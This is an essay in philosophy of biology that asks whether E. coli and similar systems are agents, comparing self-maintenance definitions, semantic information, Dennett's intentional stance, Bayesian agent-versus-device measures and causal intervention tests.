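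The last row of the table describes a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. Much of the chemotaxis in *E. coli* does not depend on metabolism, which is why Adler's mutants gathered in galactose they could not use. If the norm has to come from the cell's own needs, *E. coli*, the best-studied bacterium, may not qualify as an agent.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that Adler's account was incomplete. His cells ignored glycerol, but later researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards it at similar concentrations. *E. coli*'s attraction to proline and succinate also seems to depend on metabolism, and cells gather near oxygen only if they can use it chemically. In these cases, the cell's energy production generally affects CheA, the enzyme that the receptors also control.

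The dependence is stronger in the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't metabolise. Blocking its use of one food ends its attraction to that food but not to others. Better foods attract it more strongly.

Metabolism may also control swimming in *E. coli* more directly, without any receptors. Fumarate, which cells make as they process food, acts on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggested that metabolism might control swimming this way, but in 2010 nobody had tested the idea.

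### Simulated cells without receptors

Egbert and colleagues simulated cells to find out how much metabolism could do alone. Each cell contained a catalyst that used an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The catalyst also gradually broke down. The cell had no receptors. The more catalyst it contained, the more likely it was to tumble, so a well-fed cell stayed roughly where it was while a hungry one kept moving.

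The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, and the cells gathered around a food source. When a second food was available everywhere, the cells no longer gathered around the first, because they were already well fed. In a square with two separate sources, a chemical that blocked the use of one food ended the cells' attraction to that food but not to the other. The cells also left areas containing a metabolic poison, which they could detect only through its effect on the catalyst.

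In another test, the cells could use the food on the right only after picking up an ingredient on the left. The food attracted only the cells that had already been to the left. Finally, the researchers combined two resource gradients with a patch of poison. The cells gathered where the overall effect on their metabolism was good, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

The simulation shows that a cell can respond to its own needs without a separate system for measuring them. But the simulated cells don't fully meet the definition of an agent. The program gives each cell a boundary, so no cell has to make its own. Swimming is also the default and uses no resources, so a cell that had lost all its catalyst, and was in effect dead, would keep swimming.

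### Does the usual bacterium fail?

The answer depends on which part of the 2009 paper we apply. The main definition requires only that a change in behaviour help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Ordinary chemotaxis towards aspartate meets this requirement whenever it brings the cell to food. The mutants' chemotaxis towards galactose doesn't, although the chemistry that produces it is the same as in a normal cell.

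Barandiaran and colleagues set a stricter condition in a footnote, where they say that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the agent if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the agent. The aspartate receptor comes close to this description. At the end of the paper, they leave open what to say about adaptive mechanisms, such as reflexes, that run independently of the rest of the organism.

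On the strict reading, *E. coli* is an agent when it swims towards oxygen but not when it swims towards aspartate. Treating receptor-driven chemotaxis as a reflex in this way isn't absurd, since many people would say that someone who blinks at a puff of air hasn't done anything. But a cell surrounded by both chemicals responds to them with the same motors, so its swimming depends partly on its metabolism, and the strict reading makes agency a matter of degree.

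There is also a reason not to count the receptors against a cell's agency. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) modelled simple behaviour that responded only to metabolism and simple behaviour that responded only to the environment. Each was unable to prolong survival in some situations, but a simple switch between them could combine the two effectively. If agency is regulation for the sake of survival, a cell that had to rely entirely on its metabolism would sometimes be worse at such regulation.

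### Measuring meaningful information

Another way to apply the idea of self-maintenance is to ask whether a system's information about its environment helps it keep existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure this by scrambling the correlation between a system and its environment and seeing how far the system's viability falls. They call the information that affects viability "semantic information".

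They measure viability as negative entropy:

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system will be in state *x* at a chosen later time. *V* is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states. The value of the information is *V* with the correlation intact minus *V* with the correlation scrambled.

In their example, a food-seeker starts in the middle of a row of five places. The food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the food-seeker knows which, so it has log₂ 5 or 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from one place away, so it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the middle three places. It therefore needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The entropy of these three possibilities is

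0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 1.37 bits

The meaningful bits are the ones that affect survival; scrambling the other 0.95 bits makes no difference. Scrambling all the information lowers viability by about 22 bits, because a food-seeker that starves enters a highly disordered state.

Rocks score low on this measure because they would last just as long if someone swapped them between fields. Hurricanes also score low when measured over an hour, if they are moved to places with equally warm sea and cool air. A bird that has hidden food scores high because in an unfamiliar forest it could not find its stores and might starve.

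Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an agent. This avoids the difficulty about metabolism. If an experimenter broke the link between the sugar gradient and the cell's tumbling but left the sugar alone, *E. coli* would find less food and be more likely to die, whether the signal normally passed through a receptor or through metabolism. For Adler's mutants in galactose, breaking the link should do no harm, so their information about galactose would be meaningless.

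The result depends on the timescale. A thermostat with scrambled readings is as likely to last an hour as any other, but over a year its owner may throw it away, so having accurate information about the room then helps a thermostat survive. An observer could exclude the owner from the environment, but would need a reason.

The choice of viability function also matters, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave it to the scientist. They argue that viability is less arbitrary than a reward because it applies to any physical system and continued existence is necessary for nearly any other goal. But low entropy doesn't show that a cell is alive, since a frozen bacterium can have low entropy long after it has died. The probability of being alive would be a better measure, but researchers would have to specify which states count as living, which is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*.

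Kolchinsky and Wolpert also treat information with a negative value as misrepresentation, as when a mutant detects food and swims away from it. This makes every error harmful by definition, so their account can't cover Burge's example of an animal that survives by fleeing from harmless shadows. The mutant still has a positive amount of semantic information, because the amount includes any information that affects viability, for better or worse. By that measure it could be as much an agent as a normal cell, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures is best for identifying agents.

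More information does not necessarily make a system more viable. In *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), scrambling the information of simulated foragers had little or no effect on their lifespan until the remaining information fell below a threshold, after which further scrambling shortened their lives. This result fits Endres's suggestion that *E. coli* may not need the information it loses.

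### Agency as internal control

Other accounts also look for agency in the organism but do without a norm of survival. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define agency as a system's control over its own parts. In their view, goal-directed behaviour comes from a larger structure, or "field", that guides something inside it. For example, light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile, and the beetle gets lost if its view of the sky is blocked. When both the field and what it guides are inside the organism, the organism is directing itself. More layers of internal control allow more agency.

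Surprisingly, this implies that a bacterium following a food gradient (chemotaxis) has less agency than one swimming aimlessly where there is no gradient, because the gradient partly controls it. Babcock and McShea accept this and add that full agency is not always good for an organism, since the aimless bacterium eventually starves. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the rotating storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

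People can exercise agency without benefiting from it, as when they make free but foolish choices. But Babcock and McShea's account has trouble with the tremor. Activity in the patient's brain controls the patient's muscles, and nothing outside the body directs the movement, so the account should count the tremor as a strong case of agency. To exclude it, Babcock and McShea would need to say that some internal control is not the person's own. The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues uses normativity to exclude the tremor.

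### Agency as breaking a tie

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond objects to all definitions based on goals, including self-maintenance. If natural selection has already determined how an organism will respond to each situation, the organism is no more the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is of its own. Agency begins when an organism's inherited goals conflict and don't settle what it should do. A gazelle that sees a lion approaching can keep eating or run. For a moment the two goals balance, and the gazelle acts as an agent when it breaks the tie.

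A defender of self-maintenance can reply to the objection about selection that even a cell chemists had just assembled would have to maintain itself, and could fail. Selection explains where a natural cell's mechanisms came from, but the defender's claim is about what the cell has to do now.

The tie-breaking view also has to exclude a rock balanced on a cliff edge, which might fall to either side. Desmond answers that Newton's laws have already determined which way the rock will fall. But physical laws govern the gazelle's brain too, so for organisms Desmond asks instead whether natural selection has settled the outcome in advance. This choice is reasonable for biology, but it applies different tests to the rock and the gazelle.

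Desmond supports the view with a mathematical result showing that no general procedure can find the best policy for every problem that involves deciding with incomplete information. But a cell facing such a problem can follow a simple fixed policy, however hard it would be to prove that policy best.

Desmond leaves open whether *E. coli* is an agent. Its receptors respond to different chemicals, and when their signals conflict, the bacterium sometimes pauses, which may be a tie. To show that the cell breaks the tie as an agent, researchers would need evidence that the outcome depends on the circumstances in a way that no inherited rule explains. Random variation would not be enough, because Desmond regards a choice without a decisive input as noise. Much of what *E. coli* does next is random in this way, and so, apparently, is *Stentor*'s final decision to leave, so neither cell is yet a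 good example of tie-breaking agency.

### Viruses and robots

A virus particle outside a cell has a clear boundary but doesn't maintain it. It has no metabolism, and the host cell made its coat, so the particle fails the individuality condition. Inside a host, the viral genes take part in a network of active processes, but the cell's machinery carries out most of them, and many viruses eventually destroy the cell. The virus has descendants and adaptations without being a self-maintaining individual, so it meets a fitness criterion for agency but not a self-maintenance one. Someone who treated the whole infected cell as the system could reach another conclusion.

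Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots aren't agents because a designer or observer sets their norms. But their definition doesn't exclude robots in principle, since it doesn't require metabolism. A self-sustaining network could consist of habits or of loops between sensing and moving.

This openness is a problem because a robot vacuum cleaner seems to meet the wording of the definition. The robot uses its battery to drive, drives to its charging dock and charges its battery there. Each process depends on another and supports another, and each would stop if cut off from the rest. The robot also changes its behaviour when the battery is low, which keeps this network of processes going. Requiring the network to produce its own parts could exclude the robot, but would bring the definition much closer to metabolism, which its proposers wanted to avoid.

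If self-maintenance is enough for agency, even a habit may count as an agent. Cravings make a smoker smoke, and smoking maintains the cravings, so the habit keeps itself going through the smoker's behaviour.

### Is this compatible with the free energy principle?

The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues belongs to the enactive approach, which holds that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves. The free energy principle also concerns how things persist. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) argues that the two are compatible and responds to two objections.

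Ezequiel Di Paolo and others argue against the free energy principle that organisms undergo lasting changes, such as a caterpillar's metamorphosis into a butterfly, while a system that returns to a steady state retains no trace of its past. Another objection is that the principle's derivation generally requires neighbouring parts to affect each other equally, as Aguilera and colleagues found. If so, the principle can't describe an agent that modulates its environment without being modulated by it in the same way.

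Kiverstein and colleagues answer the point about history by appealing to systems that form temporary patterns without settling into any of them. They think active inference could describe such systems, but acknowledge that the models don't exist yet. They also defend the principle's generality, arguing that it can approximately describe agents as well as many other things. This is a weak answer to the objection about asymmetry, because a principle can apply widely and still leave out the feature that distinguishes agents.

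They also cite *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, which simulates bacterial chemotaxis with an artificial cell that learns to climb a gradient by minimising expected free energy. The paper says its model is not meant to be biologically realistic. The simulation shows that active inference can produce chemotaxis, but not that a bacterium's norms come from minimising free energy.

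Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that the enactive approach and the free energy principle need each other, because the enactive approach explains why anything matters to an organism and the free energy principle supplies the mathematics. The case for the enactive approach is persuasive, because the free energy principle needed viability to explain why a cell should prefer rich patches to poor ones. The case for the free energy principle is less persuasive, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert already express the role of information in survival mathematically, without requiring a Markov blanket or a division between sensors and effectors. But their measure doesn't test whether a system produces its own boundary, so it captures only part of the enactive definition.

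## Is agency in the system or in the description?

If self-maintenance makes a cell an agent, the cell is one whether or not anyone observes it. Daniel Dennett's account of agency starts instead with the observer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained it with a chess-playing computer. An engineer could in principle calculate the computer's next move by tracing the currents through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. A programmer could take the design stance, predicting the move from the program on the assumption that every part works as intended. An opponent has time for neither and does better to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as rational, working out which move would best serve its goals given what it knows about the position, and expecting that move.

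Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave rules for using the intentional stance. The observer attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, such as survival and food, and the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly the relevant truths its experience has made available. Dennett also claimed that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs.

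*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show where the intentional stance helps. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, the goal is much the simpler description. One part of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plays well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that makes up its mechanism.

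Dennett had to explain why the intentional stance doesn't lead us to attribute beliefs to everything. Attributing beliefs to a lectern, for example, doesn't help us predict what it will do. It behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

A harder objection is that we need the intentional stance because of our own ignorance. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. If they see only particles, they miss that the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. For Dennett, an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

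A bacterium's track contains a pattern of this kind, since countless sequences of runs and tumbles lead up the same gradient. But a marble also reaches the bottom of a bowl by countless routes, and we can explain that without attributing beliefs to it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, passes because these behaviours share the goal of getting food but probably have no common physiological explanation. A thermostat fails because one mechanism explains all its behaviour.

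*E. coli* comes close to failing too. It responds to many chemicals, but most of these signals act through CheA, so the chemistry already shows what the responses have in common. The chemistry also predicts the exceptions that Julius Adler found, whereas "it wants food" wrongly predicts that normal cells will approach every food they can use. Dennett nevertheless came to favour applying the intentional stance to cells. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) want biologists to understand cells and tissues as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)".

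Dennett's later defence was that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes such patterns as existing objectively because of mathematical facts about compression. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines this justification. Imperfect predictions are also a difficulty, because a short description can reproduce the data only with a list of its mistakes, and the two together may be no shorter than the data. For example, "It is trying to reach the sugar" would need a long list of the tumbles it fails to predict.

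### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that acts to maximise a reward function. An observer who sees only the system's inputs and outputs starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

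Here *M*ₐ is the probability that an agent would have produced the observed outputs, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. *M*_d is the corresponding probability for a device, averaged over all the rules.

The agents are allowed some mistakes. At each step an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are *A* possible actions, exactly one of them is best for a given goal at each step, and the system takes it in *K* of *T* steps. An agent with that goal then produces the track with probability

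1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *K*) × (*A* − 1)ᵀ⁻ᴷ]

where C(*T*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* steps out of *T*.

A device responds only to its immediate context. If a context occurs *n* times, and the system takes the first action *n*₁ times, the second *n*₂ times and so on, that context contributes

(*A* − 1)! × *n*₁! × *n*₂! × … / (*n* + *A* − 1)!

and *M*_d is the product over all contexts.

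For example, a system with four possible actions and four possible goals might move right ten times along a corridor, towards a balloon at the far end and away from three others. Each move is the best one for reaching the first balloon and wrong for the other three. The probability of these moves is 1/11 if the first balloon is the goal, and the other three goals add almost nothing. Each goal has a weight of one quarter, so *M*ₐ is about 1/44. All ten moves happen in the same context, facing an empty cell after a move to the right, so *M*_d is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 0.87.

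If the corridor is bent into a staircase, the system faces a wall after each move up and goes right, then faces a wall after each move right and goes up. There are now two contexts with five moves in each, and each contributes 3! × 5!/8!, or 1/56. *M*_d falls to 1/3,136 because the device description now needs two rules. The agent description still needs only one goal, so *M*ₐ stays at 1/44 and the probability of an agent rises to 0.99.

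The first result is somewhat worrying, because a ball rolling along the straight corridor would also score 0.87, rising to 0.998 after 100 moves. It would score this high because this class of devices gives no special weight to the simple rule "carry on as before". If that rule had a tenth of the weight, the ball's score after ten moves would fall to 0.18, while the staircase result would hardly change.

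Orseau and colleagues consider widening the class of devices to include every device that a computer program can describe, with shorter programs getting more weight. But a program that takes a goal and works out the best action is itself a device. The agent description can then beat the device description only by a limited margin, set by the length of that program, however long the track is. Penalising slow programs allows a larger margin, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the computation agents use to plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. An observer can therefore move the line between agents and devices by changing the penalties.

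### The gridworld experiments

The researchers tested the measure on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. These combine into 24 contexts, which allow about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The researchers chose the triangle's tracks themselves, so the experiments show whether the measure agrees with intuition, but not whether it can classify an unknown system.

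| Track | More probable description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the measure also classed it as a device, although someone might say that it wanted to avoid walls. On another track the triangle seemed to switch goals, heading for one balloon and then for another. It counted as an agent by a very large margin if the observer allowed agents to switch goals, and as a device otherwise.

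The random track shows a weakness of forcing a choice between two descriptions. A model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter at every step would have predicted the moves better than either class did, so the 92 per cent probability of "device" means only that devices predicted them slightly less badly than the other class.

### What a run-and-tumble track would need to show

This matters for *E. coli*, whose movements are largely random. The simplified cell runs for 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. If it decides every tenth of a second whether to tumble, one run each way contains 22 decisions. An agent that wanted attractant and knew its direction would keep running on the way up and tumble at once on the way down. The cell makes the best decision only 12 times, 11 on the way up and once on the way down, when it finally tumbles.

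Describing a device that ignores the gradient and tumbles at random in one decision out of 11 predicts this track far better. Once the error rates in both descriptions have settled at their best values, each further pair of runs multiplies the odds in favour of the device description by several thousand.

That comparison is unfair because the cell doesn't know its direction. The general framework allows agents with uncertain beliefs, and an agent with as little information as *E. coli* would also keep running most of the time. Mattingly and colleagues found that real cells climb at about two thirds of the maximum speed their information allows, so "it climbs about as well as it can" is a reasonable prediction. But describing the cell as a device that compares the last second with the three before it gives much the same prediction and takes no longer, so on this measure the bacterium is about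 level with the thermostat.

A cell would clearly count as an agent only if its behaviour could be predicted from its goal but not from its immediate context. If the ten moves in the corridor example had been five up and five right, all in the same context and best for one balloon, the probability of an agent would be 0.9994. The equivalent for a bacterium would be two cells with the same recent history of concentrations that acted differently because different actions led to food. Swimming down a gradient to get round a barrier would be good evidence of agency if the cell did it only when there was a barrier. Nothing in the known chemistry of *E. coli* suggests that it can do this.

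Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, would look instead at how efficiently living systems, from single cells up, search for solutions. A cell's track can provide a measure of this efficiency. The simplified cell climbs a millimetre in about ten minutes, whereas a cell with no bias would make no steady progress. But a marble also reaches the bottom of a bowl efficiently, so efficiency distinguishes cells from marbles here only because the proposal is restricted to living systems.

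### Goals and beliefs for every system

A system has "as-if agency" if it can usefully be described as having goals and beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study as-if agency while staying neutral on whether true agency requires anything more. They describe a system by its policy alone. An observer imagines the system in an environment that sometimes produces a "success", which the system may not be able to detect. If no other policy would give a higher probability of at least one success, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success.

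Every system provably has at least one interpretation as an agent, as we would expect given that a trivial reward can be fitted to any behaviour. A policy is also provably the single best one for some imagined environment if and only if it involves no randomness. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. A stone could therefore be described as falling the way it does because it believes that falling any other way would make success impossible.

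The beliefs an observer attributes to a system can be odd even when the goal is ordinary. Suppose a cell needs to reach sugar only once. There is a 90% chance that it has already done so and is now in pond X, and a 10% chance that it hasn't and is in pond Y. The cell can't tell which pond it is in. It does best to act as if it were in Y, because it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer who explains its behaviour by this goal may therefore attribute to it the belief that it is in Y, even though it is probably in X.

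In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call their second result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. They say their work calls into question whether one such attempt, the approach of Orseau and colleagues, can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem defeats the definition of an agent as anything optimal for some goal, but it is less damaging to a measure that gives complicated goals less weight, because the stone's ruinous environment takes as long to describe as the stone's behaviour. The weights then need a justification. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what a system can compute or remember.

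Those limits also mean that random tumbling doesn't by itself count against treating *E. coli* as an agent, because randomness can be the best policy for a system with little memory. A driver who must take the second exit to get home, but can't remember whether the first has gone by, will fail by always exiting or by never exiting. Tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

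### Reading a physical system as a reasoner

A related approach interprets the states inside a system as well as its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues attribute Bayesian beliefs to these states and test whether the system updates those beliefs correctly. The beliefs need not be true, because the test never refers to the real environment. A system with finitely many states can have a nontrivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If random molecular collisions give every change of state in a cell some tiny probability, only trivial beliefs pass this exact test. A version for approximate reasoning might do better, but the 2021 paper leaves that to later work.

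Virgo, Biehl and colleagues add goals and actions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). The observer chooses a "good set" of conditions that the system is supposed to maintain. If the system can stay in the good set indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and acting in ways that suit those beliefs. This theorem covers all such regulators, while Conant and Ashby's covered only the simplest optimal ones. It applies to systems without randomness, and the beliefs concern what is possible, not how probable it is.

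For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, so the temperature cycles between 19 and 21. Just before each step, the room is always at 19 or 20 degrees if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. Each new reading changes this belief as correct reasoning would.

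A doorstop also meets the definition. It has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated that belief is. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and guide the search for the next. They place most systems between these extremes. Unlike the doorstop, *E. coli* has states that change with its surroundings, but it can rule out very few possibilities. They acknowledge that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the regularities that make an interpretation possible are real.

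### Four choices about a bacterium

Abel and colleagues make the most general case for the observer's role. They take the three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues and split the third into two: having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that each of the four conditions depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments about where the system ends, which causes matter, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting.

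An observer can draw the boundary of *E. coli* in more than one place. It could include the flagella, which are outside the membrane, or it could enclose only the signalling proteins and leave the motors outside. In the second case, the system's action would be the amount of phosphate on CheY, and the motors' random switching would belong to the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a similar choice about a learning program, whose random number generator can be inside or outside the agent. Moving the boundary can change which policy is best.

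The source of action depends on the variables in the observer's causal model. A model of chemotaxis with only two variables, the change in attractant and the chance of a tumble, makes the cell look passive, rather like a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. Adding the cell's energy supply and the fluctuations in CheA makes the cell look more like a source of action, since it also tumbles when nothing outside has changed. An experimenter can test some causal claims by intervening, but still has to choose the variables.

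A bacterium's goal could be to reach attractant, to grow or to leave descendants. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can say that this is its goal, so we need a further principle to determine which goals are meaningful, which for Dennett is usefulness.

Whether the cell adapts depends on what counts as a change in its behaviour. If its rule is how it responds to the present concentration, it adapts, because its methyl groups alter that response within seconds. If its rule is to compare the concentration over the last second with that over the previous three seconds, it does not adapt, because that rule stays fixed.

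### Does this make the choice arbitrary?

The earlier objection that frame-dependent agency would not be objective comes from Brett Kagan and colleagues, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, since the best poker player can lose through bad luck. They would look at how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and in Class III systems the rule itself changes with the system's past activity:

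*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Here *I* is the input, *R* the response, *T* the current rule and *G* the way the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though a Class III system is not necessarily an agent.

A system's class still depends on how we describe it. *E. coli* is in Class III if we treat its methyl groups as changing the rule, because they respond to the cell's own earlier activity. It is in Class II if we treat them as part of its memory, because the chemistry that governs them stays the same. We can redescribe any Class III system this way by counting *T* as memory and treating the two equations as one fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues even put thermostats in two classes, with on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

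A property can depend on a frame and still be real. A train's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a passenger's seat. Both figures are correct, and anyone can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues' case for frames lacks a comparable rule for converting a verdict on agency in one frame into a verdict in another. They also leave a precise definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim to later work.

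Abel and colleagues' argument also supports less than they conclude. They say that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. But on the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts in some cases. In other cases, every plausible set could still agree. A rock seems to be one such case, since it counts as an agent only in frames that allow goals it could never fail to meet. A person looking for lunch counts as an agent in any frame chosen with prediction in mind. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, and a choice made for that reason isn't arbitrary.

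*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if Dennett's criterion is right, the usefulness of ascribing agency to an AI system is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. This kind of evidence is weak for *E. coli*, because a short description of its chemistry predicts its swimming just as well as ascribing agency does.

Researchers can still compare systems without agreeing on a single correct frame, because once they fix a frame, the result depends on the systems. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agency relative to what an observer measures and over what period, but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because its claims compare systems under matched choices. We can compare the bacterium and the thermostat in the same way. If we judge agency only by which description predicts better, the two are nearly equal. If we require the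 goal to come from the system's own need to keep existing, the bacterium has a claim to be an agent and the thermostat does not.

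## Does a cell change its behaviour when the consequences change?

A bacterium's behaviour is hard to distinguish from a thermostat's when an observer watches them only in their usual surroundings. An experimenter could change what their actions lead to and see whether they act differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

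Under the causal definition, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. The causal definition takes into account what a system would do in other circumstances. Orseau and colleagues' measure uses only what the system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

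### How an intervention reveals an agent

Kenton and colleagues explain the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

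*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

In their example *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.9, which makes right the better choice. Changing either number reverses the answer, and changing both restores it:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
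| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each of these three variables with another, called its mechanism, which represents the rule that governs it. The mechanism for the position is *p*, the one for the cheese is *q*, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow wherever another mechanism responds. For the mouse, arrows run from *p* and *q* to the policy. They point the opposite way from the ordinary arrows, because the ice and the cheese affect the mouse only after it has chosen.

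The mouse can respond to the change only if it can find out about it. So the experimenter makes the same change in every trial, lets the mouse learn, and measures the policy it settles on. Moving the cheese in a single later trial would reveal nothing, because the mouse would have had no chance to adapt.

Two more interventions identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. If the experimenter moves the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse should also stop adapting to the location of the cheese. A system that kept adapting would not be doing so for the sake of the consequences.

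This definition excludes any chain of causes in which no mechanism responds to another. It also excludes a thermostat on its own. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

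*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent must be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. This is much harder to check in a cell, because a microscope can show a change in behaviour but not a representation of outcomes.

### When the attractant leads to starvation

If an experimenter put *E. coli* in a chamber where a harmless but indigestible attractant was most concentrated far from any food, a cell that climbed the gradient would go hungry. As far as anyone knows, a single cell would climb anyway. Adler's mutants, which gathered in galactose they could not use, were in nearly this position. The cell's methyl groups would adjust to the attractant, but not to whether the cell then found food.

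Hunger might change the cell's swimming, because some of its chemotaxis depends on metabolism. A cell that left the attractant when its energy ran low would do well in this chamber, but it might only be following an inherited rule that would fail in another one. Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that the experimenter can impose any rule connecting a variable to its causes. Adapting to one reversal therefore falls far short of what the proof requires, though one clear failure to adapt is informative.

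A lineage could adapt better than a single cell. Suppose ordinary cells in the chamber divide every 90 minutes because they feed badly, while mutants that ignore the attractant divide every hour. If one cell in a million is a mutant at the start, the ratio of mutants to ordinary cells doubles every three hours, and the two are equally common after about 60 hours. Tagkopoulos and colleagues saw a real lineage adapt in a similar way when they reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen.

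The tests for a goal also work on the lineage. If the experimenter arranged for every cell to leave the same number of descendants however much it ate, selection would no longer favour cells that fed well, and the lineage would stop responding to the location of the food. Food is therefore a means, and leaving descendants plays the role of the goal, as cheese does for the mouse.

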